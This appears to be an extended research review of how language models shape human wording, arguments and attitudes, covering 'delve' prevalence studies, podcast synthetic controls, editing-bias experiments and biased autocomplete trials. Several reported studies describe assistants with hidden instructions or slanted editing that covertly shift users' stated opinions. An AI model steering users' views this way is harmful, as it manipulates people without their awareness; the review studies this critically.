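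| Method | Texts | Date | Estimated share with AI wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Computer science abstracts | Early 2024 | 18% or 35% |
| Mixture | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 23% |
| Word-frequency gap | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Large set of marker words | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| Large set of marker words | Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
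| Large set of marker words | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% |

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) found that some groups of marker words behave quite differently in abstracts and in full texts, so a list that works for one may not suit the other. The increase between 2024 and 2025 measured with one method is therefore better evidence than any comparison between methods.

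None of these figures measures a change in scientists' views. Kobak and colleagues chose words that fit any subject because the use of content words also rises and falls with events, but no one can tell what a paper claims from words that fit any subject.

Country comparisons are also easy to misread. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of 2025 papers from South Korea were written with AI assistance, compared with 28% of those from the UK. British authors may use AI less, or they may be more likely to delete words that sound odd to a native speaker. Kobak and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own country results.

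### Measuring uptake in unscripted speech

In a written text, "delve" may come from a chatbot's draft or from the author's own vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this ambiguity by studying podcast conversations. A much larger 2026 version uses 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

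The researchers kept an episode only if a ten-minute extract had at least two speakers and four exchanges, and a classifier rated the audio as spontaneous. They trained the classifier on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and filler words. It was about 90% accurate, so some scripted talk probably remains. They also used a language model to check what the target words meant in context, which excluded mentions of Taylor Swift from the count for "swift".

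To find out which words ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues asked three GPT models to polish scientific abstracts written by people. A word's GPT score is

ln(odds in the polished versions) − ln(odds in the originals),

where the odds are the share of texts containing the word divided by the share without it. A word in 1% of originals and 20% of polished versions has odds of 0.0101 and 0.25, and a score of 3.2. The published score combines results across models, prompts and sources of abstracts. "Delve" came top with a score above 4, meaning that polishing multiplied its odds by more than 50.

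### Building a synthetic control for "delve"

A rise in "delve" after November 2022 could be part of a trend that had started earlier, so Yakura and colleagues needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT. They used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for the treated case, here a word, out of untreated ones. Economists often use it to estimate a law's effect on one state by comparing that state with a weighted average of others.

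They first excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because speakers who switched to "delve" would say its synonyms less often. They also excluded words that ChatGPT clearly over- or underuses. From the rest they took the 100 words whose popularity had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release. The synthetic control at time *t* is

w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀(t),

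where each *y* is the log frequency of one of these donor words. The weights can't be negative, they add up to 1, and Yakura and colleagues chose them to match "delve" as closely as possible before the release. Most came out at practically zero. "Arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars" together have 82% of the weight. Their meanings are irrelevant, since all they have to do is predict the path "delve" would have taken.

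In science and technology podcasts, the average gap 13 to 18 months after the release was 44%. The gap would be that large if, for example, "delve" appeared in 3.6% of episodes in a month and its synthetic control was at 2.5%.

| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after release (95% interval) | November 2025 to April 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
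| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample across categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

To test whether the 44% could be due to chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT favoured it too. Relative to how well each control had fitted before ChatGPT's release, no donor word departed from its control as sharply as "delve" did. The p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce. Dropping the ten podcasts that used "delve" most made almost no difference.

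The rise in "delve" is convincing for science and technology podcasts, borderline for business and weaker for education. The sample across categories shows no clear rise, so the 44% is not evidence that English speakers in general took up the word. The later fall in science and technology podcasts can't be clearly distinguished from a return to normal, because its interval includes zero. The sample across categories ended up below its control, although it had never clearly risen. Perhaps more people learned to avoid "delve" than had ever adopted it. The control may also have become less reliable, since by then it was projecting more than three years ahead.

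Words other than "delve" also became more common. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their controls in the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, and 2 clearly fell. Yakura and colleagues repeated the test as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found no comparable acceleration, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT merely favoured words whose use was already accelerating. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

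*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, gives partial support. It compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. AI-associated words rose by roughly a quarter overall, while their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the larger study's figure, but the increase was not statistically significant because the word appeared only about 30 times before and 50 times after. "Crucial" fell by 25% but rose in the data of Yakura and colleagues. The two studies used different podcasts, and only one had a synthetic control, so results for single words are less reliable than the overall pattern. Anderson and colleagues also warn that "align" may have risen because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values.

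Podcast data cannot show whether a speaker picked up "delve" from a chatbot's answer, an article that a chatbot had edited, or another guest. This is an advantage for measuring total influence, because the estimate compares actual usage with a world in which ChatGPT never came out, and so includes spillover. The main threat is that ChatGPT may have affected the donor words too, in which case the gap would measure how much more it affected "delve" than them. Other causal designs make different assumptions about what would have happened without AI.

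### An experiment with neutral words

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. In a game, 496 participants tried to guess which of six pictures a chatbot had been shown. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup" or "sofa" rather than "couch", with the word chosen at random for each participant. After each of the 12 rounds, participants described the picture aloud.

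Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%, compared with 61% and 17% during the game, so most of the effect lasted through the break. When they later chose directly between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

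Because the words were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. This rules out the possibility, hard to exclude with podcasts, that people and models were drifting towards the same words independently. The experiment is less informative about how long the effect lasts, since everything happened in one session. The setting may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants were describing the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so it made sense to reuse terms that had already worked. The forced choice involved no such player, and the chatbot's advantage there was smaller.

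According to Yakura and colleagues, the effect is about as large as the one earlier studies found when people talk to each other. A chatbot may therefore influence a person's word choice no more than a friend does, although it talks to far more people.

### Why word markers fade

"Delve" worked as a marker because early ChatGPT models used it far more often than human authors did. When GPT-3.5 Turbo polished abstracts, it multiplied the odds of the word appearing by about 380. GPT-4 Turbo multiplied them by 100 and GPT-4o by 40, while GPT-5 used "delve" slightly less than the human authors had. GPT-5 also no longer overuses most of the other signature words.

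People's word use also changed. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell from about 22 to 15 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2024 and early 2025, and suggest that it may have acquired a stigma. In podcasts the word peaked around mid-2024, when OpenAI made GPT-4o available for free and jokes and articles about "delve" were spreading. Either the new model or a stigma could explain the timing, so the podcast data cannot separate the two explanations.

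A marker can therefore fall while AI influence grows. Suppose 20% of speakers regularly use a chatbot that overuses "delve", and the word appears in 5% of their conversations and 2.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 3%, a fifth above normal. Two years later, 60% of speakers use chatbots, but the new models no longer overuse the word and the rate is back to 2.5%. Anyone tracking "delve" would conclude that the influence had disappeared, although three times as many people now use a chatbot and might be picking up other words or arguments from it.

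Avoidance also makes word frequencies harder to interpret. If podcasters now say "delve" less than they would have without ChatGPT, AI has still changed how they speak. Adoption and avoidance could also cancel out, leaving the word's frequency unchanged.

Researchers can slow this decay by tracking many words, including ordinary ones such as "these" that few writers think to avoid, and by updating the list as new models come out. A fixed list from 2024 will probably undercount AI wording in papers drafted with newer models, and readers could easily mistake a fall in its estimates for scientists giving up AI.

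### From words to views

Together, the podcasts and the experiment are good evidence that people pick up wording from models even when they are not copying text. They are not evidence that people also adopt the models' opinions, since a podcaster can say "delve" while disagreeing with a chatbot's views.

Some words do carry a view. Calling the town's proposed car charge a "clean air charge" presents it as a health measure, while "driver tax" presents it as a burden. Residents who adopted one of these terms as readily as the participants adopted "mug" would also be adopting its framing. The experiment can't show whether they would, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose familiar pairs with no strong difference in tone. People may have no reason to resist "mug", but a resident who opposes the charge has a good reason to resist "clean air charge". Repeating the game with loaded terms,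 and asking participants what they think of the charge, would show how much that resistance matters.

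## Measuring changes in stance and argument

To find out whether residents who say "clean air charge" have also changed their arguments about it, a researcher has to classify the positions and arguments in their letters, whatever the wording, and compare them with those in letters written without AI. This comes closer to measuring ideas and values than a text detector does, but it still measures only what people write. A difference between the two sets of letters can be attributed to AI influence only if nothing else explains it.

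### Building and applying an argument inventory

The researcher starts with a question narrow enough to have recognisable answers, such as whether the town should charge cars to enter its centre. "Transport" would be too broad, because a rise in letters about buses would look like a change in argument.

The next step is to list the arguments and frames people use on that question, with a definition and an example of each. The list should draw on old letters, recent letters and chatbots' answers. A list drawn only from chatbots' answers might omit the mother's worry about her son's asthma, and researchers using it could not detect that her argument had disappeared. Arguments that aren't on the list go in an "other" category, and if that category grows, the list needs revising.

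Coders then read each letter and record its stance and its arguments separately, because either can change without the other. Concern for low-paid drivers can lead one resident to oppose the charge and another to support it with exemptions. Letters that call the charge unfair to low earners belong in the same argument category, whatever examples they use. Coders should not know when a letter was written, since someone who expects chatbots to spread the fairness argument may find it more readily in recent letters.

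Embeddings avoid the need for an inventory of arguments, because a program can use them to measure how close whole letters, or single claims in them, are in meaning. This can pick up arguments nobody anticipated, but a similarity score does not show which argument has spread, and it depends on style and examples as well as content. Explicit categories are easier to interpret, but the result depends on the choice of categories. Merging "air quality" and "noise" into "quality of life" would hide a shift from one to the other.

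### Shares and entropy in a small example

Suppose each letter makes one main argument, and the coders find these shares:

| Main argument | Reference letters | Recent letters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair to low-paid drivers | 25% | 55% |
| Cleaner air | 25% | 25% |
| Less traffic | 25% | 15% |
| Harm to shops | 25% | 5% |

Entropy condenses such a list into one measure of diversity:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

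where pᵢ is the share of argument *i*. Four equal shares give 2 bits, the maximum for four categories. The recent letters give 0.47 + 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.22, or about 1.6 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H turns this into an effective number of arguments, which falls from 4 to about 3. Another way to express the change is that two letters picked at random now make the same argument 39% of the time, up from 25%.

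Entropy does not show which argument gained. If the argument about harm to shops had risen to 55% and the argument about fairness had fallen to 5%, the result would still be 1.6 bits, so a study should also publish the shares. A fall in entropy is also not necessarily bad. Residents may have dropped the argument about shops because the council published good evidence against it.

Small samples make opinion look less diverse than it is, because rare arguments drop out by chance. In a town where the four arguments are equally common, the true entropy is 2 bits, but samples of 20 letters have an average entropy of about 1.9 bits. A researcher with 20 old letters and 500 recent ones should therefore compare samples of equal size.

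### Checking human and model coders

Coders who chose categories at random would sometimes agree, so researchers usually report agreement beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders both use the four categories in the proportions above, their expected chance agreement on the recent letters is 39%. If they actually agree on 80% of those letters, κ is 0.41 / 0.61, or 0.67. The same 80% agreement on the reference letters gives a κ of 0.73, because chance agreement there is 25%.

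A language model can code thousands of letters cheaply, but it may share the bias under study. If a chatbot presents the charge mainly as a matter of fairness, the model behind it may also code an ambiguous letter as a fairness argument. A second model trained on similar text could make the same mistake, so high agreement between models is only weak evidence that the coding is correct.

Errors do the most harm when they differ between the groups being compared. Suppose every resident takes a side, but a model codes 15% of AI-worded letters as neutral because it misclassifies balanced phrasing as the lack of a position, an error it doesn't make with human prose. If AI-worded letters go from none to 60% of the total, the share coded as neutral will rise by 9 percentage points even though no one has changed their position. To detect this, researchers need to have people code a random sample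 from each group without seeing the model's labels, then estimate the model's error rate for each group separately.

Published checks are often less specific. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 grade the quality of essays, and two people graded 83 of them. The two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and the model's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.77 for creative essays and 0.73 for argumentative ones. These are respectable results for ranking essays by quality, but they provide no evidence about how well the model codes stance. A rank correlation would also stay just as high if the model gave every essay one point too many.

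### Whether AI assistance narrows the range of ideas

Several early experiments found that AI help made different people's writing more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises one by Padmakumar and He, in which people who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced less varied wording and content than people who wrote alone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike.

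More recent work suggests that the effect depends on what people use AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and a short explanation of it, and the rest thought of their own metaphor and received AI help only with the explanation. Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of the others on the same topic, so higher numbers mean more similar ideas.

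| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Polished the explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that ideas from AI clearly made the metaphors more alike, with an estimated effect of 0.036. Polishing had no detectable effect, but the estimate of 0.007 (p = 0.516) implies a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.03. The true effect of polishing could therefore be zero, or it could be most of the size estimated for AI-supplied ideas.

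The polished group also became significantly more similar than the group without AI, but only when the embeddings included the AI-polished explanations. Analysing only the complete texts could easily have led to the mistaken conclusion that polishing narrows people's ideas. Studies that embed whole essays are open to the same mistake.

The experiment by Kumar and colleagues is closer to public debate, since each participant wrote an argumentative essay as well as a creative one. A model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers compared the points' embeddings. Average similarity was 0.735 among people without AI and 0.748 among those with one assistant (p = 0.033). Among people with two assistants in different roles, such as one that raised counterarguments and another that checked evidence, it was 0.737, practically the same as without AI. However, the difference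 between one and two assistants was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), so the evidence that a second assistant keeps the points more varied is only suggestive. The researchers also excluded 41% of the people they recruited, and they suspect that many of those excluded were bots.

It is hard to tell whether a rise from 0.735 to 0.748 matters, because it doesn't translate into a number of lost arguments, as a change in coded shares would. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) also cites contrary evidence from an analysis of 880,000 texts, in which language models made writing more uniform but left its core content unchanged. Together, these results support the conclusion that people's ideas become more alike when AI supplies them, but there is little sign so far that AI polishing has the same effect.

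Dong and Yakura also tested simulated participants as a substitute for a reference group. They gave three models every participant's background details and asked them to write as those people would. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, including the people who had taken ideas from AI. A researcher who used simulated residents to represent debate without AI would therefore underestimate how varied that debate had been, and could miss a real decline in variety.

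### An essay experiment and its heavy users

Diversity can fall without any change in the balance of opinion, so stance has to be measured separately. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to have access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked, and 45 to write without a model. In the group with access, 28 people generated little or none of their text with the model and 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

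The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. This figure is a relative increase, not the share of essays that were neutral. It could describe a rise from 30% to 51% or from 40% to 68%.

Participants also chose for themselves whether to use the model heavily, so this contrast is not randomised. People without a firm opinion have more reason to let a model write for them. Suppose the model had no effect, and 40% of participants would have written a neutral essay with or without it. Then 18 of the 45 people without access and 22 of the 55 with access would write neutral essays. If 18 of those 22 became heavy users, self-selection alone would raise the neutral share among the 27 heavy users from 40% to 67%.

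In that scenario, only 4 of the 28 light users would write neutral essays, far fewer than in the control group. Abdulhai and colleagues report that light users' essays were similar to the control group's on a map of embeddings. This is some evidence that self-selection is not the whole explanation, although the map does not measure stance directly. A sounder test would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not, because random assignment makes those groups alike on average. It would probably show a smaller difference, since half of the 55 hardly used the model to write.

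A further concern is that GPT-4o classified essays that a smaller model from the same family had helped to write. Even if its codes were right, someone who submitted a neutral essay may not have held a neutral opinion. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, but rated them as less in their own voice. Some may have submitted an essay that did not express their opinion.

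### Drafts revised by people and by models

A second study in the same paper has a better baseline for each text. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The student's revision shows roughly how the essay would have changed without AI, and because every essay was revised both ways, self-selection cannot explain the difference between the student and AI revisions.

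The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a small distance in varied directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. In their general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, removing much of the first-person experience. In one example, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits. Claude Haiku's version added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

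Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter the meaning of essays even when asked for minimal or grammatical edits, but their prompts support only part of this conclusion. The "minimal" prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which allows large changes. The grammar prompt was stricter, and the changes were much smaller. Without the expert's comments, Gemini's revisions shifted the essays by 0.347 under the "minimal" prompt but only 0.039 under the grammar prompt, measured with the same embedding model. On a second embedding model, adding the comments increased Gemini's shift under the grammar prompt from 0.012 to 0.033, perhaps because some of them asked for changes in content.

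Embedding shifts also mix changes in argument with changes in style. The study is strong evidence that models rewrite far more than students do, and its examples show that models sometimes change a conclusion. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to code the stance and arguments of each draft and both of its revisions.

### Criteria in peer reviews

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared about 18,000 reviews from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. For each of roughly 9,000 papers, they took one review that Pangram had labelled human and one it had labelled AI. A model picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table shows some of their results, converted into shares of reviews.

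| What the review mentions | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| Clarity as a weakness | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Writing and presentation as a weakness | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Generalisation as a weakness | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Scalability as a weakness | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% |

AI reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper's abstract calls this difference a full point, but it is 0.3 points.

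Both groups reviewed the same papers, so differences in quality between papers cannot explain these results, but differences between reviewers might. Reviewers short of time may be more likely to use AI and also less likely to comment on the writing, whether or not they use it. Some of the "AI" reviews could also contain a reviewer's own criticisms, worded by a model. The comparison is therefore good evidence that authors receive different criticism in AI-worded reviews, but weaker evidence that AI changed what any reviewer thought important.

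### Directional shifts when models edit posts

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether editing pushes opinions in a particular direction. They had nine models improve human-written social media posts or turn short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. The instructions told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

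Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each used a different embedding model to compare the text's embedding with the average embedding of human texts labelled "in favour" and the average of those labelled "against". The final score was an average of the five that gave more weight to the more accurate classifiers. The bias of an edit was the edited text's score minus the original text's score.

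This score measures how confident the classifiers are about which side a text is on, which is not quite the same as how strongly the text argues. One ironic feminist post scored 0.70, and an edited version that openly declared pride in feminism scored 0.97, though the writer may have been just as committed in the first version. But if editing only made opinions clearer, posts in favour would score higher and posts against would score lower, and the changes would roughly cancel in a balanced sample. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead found shifts in one direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts towards feminism and abortion rights and against atheism.

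Sometimes the edited text took the opposite stance from the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main analysis because a user would be unlikely to publish one.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
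| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Some reversals are plain misreadings. Another model, Ministral, rewrote a sarcastic post with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax as a sincere call for climate action. Others may be errors by the classifiers, which were 82% accurate on feminism. If human posts against feminism tend to be ruder than those in favour, the classifiers may have learned to associate politeness with support, and so mistake a more polite edit for a change of side. Researchers could test this conjecture by coding a sample of the edits. Some evidence suggests that the scores do respond to opinion. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to take increasingly conservative viewpoints, its shift towards abortion rights weakened and then reversed.

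The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion on every topic. The correlation between these stated opinions and the editing biases was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. Models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts against it. A developer therefore can't rely on an opinion questionnaire to predict how a model will change its users' posts.

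Instructions can also bias a chatbot's output. In a separate test, Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post. They used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Most of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post, compared with 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts. When they removed an instruction that included "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts and the model were the same in both conditions, so the instruction was a cause of the bias.

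### A model of how small edits add up

If many people read edited posts and then write posts of their own, a small shift could grow. Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how opinions spread in a network. In each round, a person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the messages they receive:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average message received.

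The weight λ is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, AI edits every message, pulling it towards a neutral point ν:

message = m × sender's opinion + (1 − m) × ν.

The closer *m* is to 1, the lighter the edit. If λ = 0.3, *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, and everyone starts at 0.5, the first edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03. Readers then move to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521, and their next messages start from there.

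| Round | Opinion | Message after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Equilibrium | 0.557 | 0.581 |

Opinion settles about 0.057 above where it began, nearly twice the shift from a single edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the general result is

equilibrium shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × shift from one edit.

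Here the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. If stubbornness (λ) is 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.63 and opinion moves by 0.019, less than the first edit moved a message. At m = 0.9, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.47.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma's output. When 60% of users had their posts edited, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. The simulation includes spillover, since the other 40% read the edited posts and can shift too.

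These equilibria are calculations, and nobody has observed them on a real platform. Only the network and the editing patterns come from data. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the levels of stubbornness. They also assumed that AI users publish every edit and that readers respond to an edited post as they would to the writer's own words. In practice, a resident might delete a sentence that misrepresents her, or discount a post that sounds like a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that measuring the real effect would require a large study of users on an online platform.

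## Measuring changes in people's attitudes and norms

Coding letters cannot show how far AI has changed people's opinions, because opinions and texts can change separately. A resident may turn against the car charge after reading a chatbot's answer about it, but never write to anyone. Another may send the council a chatbot's letter that takes a firmer position than her own, as some heavy users in the money-and-happiness experiment may have done with their essays. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they think. An answer that researchers treat as a sign of AI influence is called an attitudinal marker.

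A single rating captures little of a person's attitude. Ana rates her support for the charge at 7 out of 10 with or without the chatbot, but her main reason could have changed from air quality to traffic. A survey can detect this kind of change in framing if it also records how sure people are and which reasons matter most to them.

### The basic experiment

Researchers first ask people what they think of the charge. They then randomly assign half of them to discuss it with a chatbot and the other half, the control group, to discuss something unrelated, such as holidays. Everyone answers the same questions again with no chatbot available, and once more some weeks later. Suppose average support comes out as follows:

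| | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the charge | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Discussed holidays | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **0.6** | **0.2** |

Support also rose in the control group, perhaps because of the council's publicity. Without that group, the researchers would have concluded that 0.5 points of the chatbot's effect lasted for four weeks, when only 0.2 did.

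People who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to be consistent, so a baseline survey taken minutes before the conversation can hide a real effect. Giving the survey weeks earlier reduces this problem, but some participants won't come back.

Small effects also need large samples. Researchers often express an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

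n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. For d = 0.2, that is about 390 people. If the effect halves by the follow-up, detecting what remains takes about 1,570. A good baseline helps a great deal, because it lets researchers subtract differences that existed beforehand. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the required numbers fall by almost two thirds.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

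*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a Cornell University experiment as the first to show that writing with an AI tool can sway the writer's opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, in which 1,506 Americans each wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

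Both assistants changed what people wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards. Judges who labelled the posts sentence by sentence found that participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. In the survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on survey answers was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. At d = 0.22, a randomly chosen person from the group with the favourable assistant would be more favourable than one from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. Because the two assistants pushed opinion in opposite directions, merely having an assistant cannot explain the result.

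The effect on the posts was about d = 0.5, more than twice the effect on attitudes, so anyone who inferred the change in opinion from the posts would probably overestimate it. Part of the gap may be due to measurement, since one survey question is noisier than five or more labelled sentences, and noise makes *d* smaller. Convenience also contributed. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds moved further towards the assistant's side in their writing than those who took four to six minutes, although the slower writers moved too.

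The assistant in this experiment had an unusually strong slant, and 86% of the whole sentences it suggested supported the intended side. Participants took the survey in the same session, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues think it was probably temporary. Their paper covers only one topic, but Waldron reports that the team found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment on another.

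### Attitude change with little or no AI text

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances*, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs.

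| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Essay topic | Standardised testing in schools | Death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Source of suggestions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Compared with | Unaided writers, and people who read a list of the AI's arguments | Each person's attitude weeks earlier, and a control group |
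| Warnings about bias | None | Before or after writing |

In the first experiment, participants with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, this difference would be a *d* of just under 0.4. In the second experiment, participants moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not. The second design is stronger because it shows change in the same people and covers four topics.

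The assistant also influenced people more than the static list of its arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that part of the effect comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the timing also differed. One group saw the list once, before writing, while the other received suggestions as they wrote, closer to the final survey.

Psychologists have several explanations for why writing might change the writer's opinion. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. The arguments they have just used may also come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. The first two would apply only if the assistant had changed the essay, but a suggestion could bring an argument to mind even if the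 writer rejected it.

Participants who rejected every suggestion are the most important for anyone relying on text detectors. They made up about a quarter of the assisted writers in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues and about 30% in the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Their essays contained no text inserted by the assistant, so a perfect text detector would classify them as human-written. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even in this group, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports shifts in some people who used none of the suggested text.

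Williams-Ceci's own statement to Dolan is less definite. She said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could refer to an average over everyone. That average could shift even if the participants who accepted nothing did not. If the 30% who accepted nothing did not move, a shift of 0.64 points among the rest would still produce an overall shift of 0.45.

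A separate result for people who accepted no suggestions would be more informative, but these people selected themselves, like the heavy users in the money-and-happiness experiment, and may already have held firmer opinions. A better test would randomly assign some people to see suggestions they cannot insert. So far, there is good evidence that biased suggestions change attitudes on average, and weaker evidence that they do so when none of the suggested text ends up in the essay.

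### Asking people whether AI influenced them

Most participants did not think the assistants were biased. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, about three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the earlier experiment, only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's opinion and 30% of those who opposed it said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. The wording probably exaggerates how unaware people were, because someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided could have agreed.

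Participants also tended to deny that the assistant had affected them. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", and 34% of those who shared its opinion agreed, compared with about 20% of those who opposed it. Many of the denials could be correct. The share who said social media is good for society was 10 percentage points higher with the favourable assistant, a difference that could arise if the assistant changed the answers of only one person in ten.

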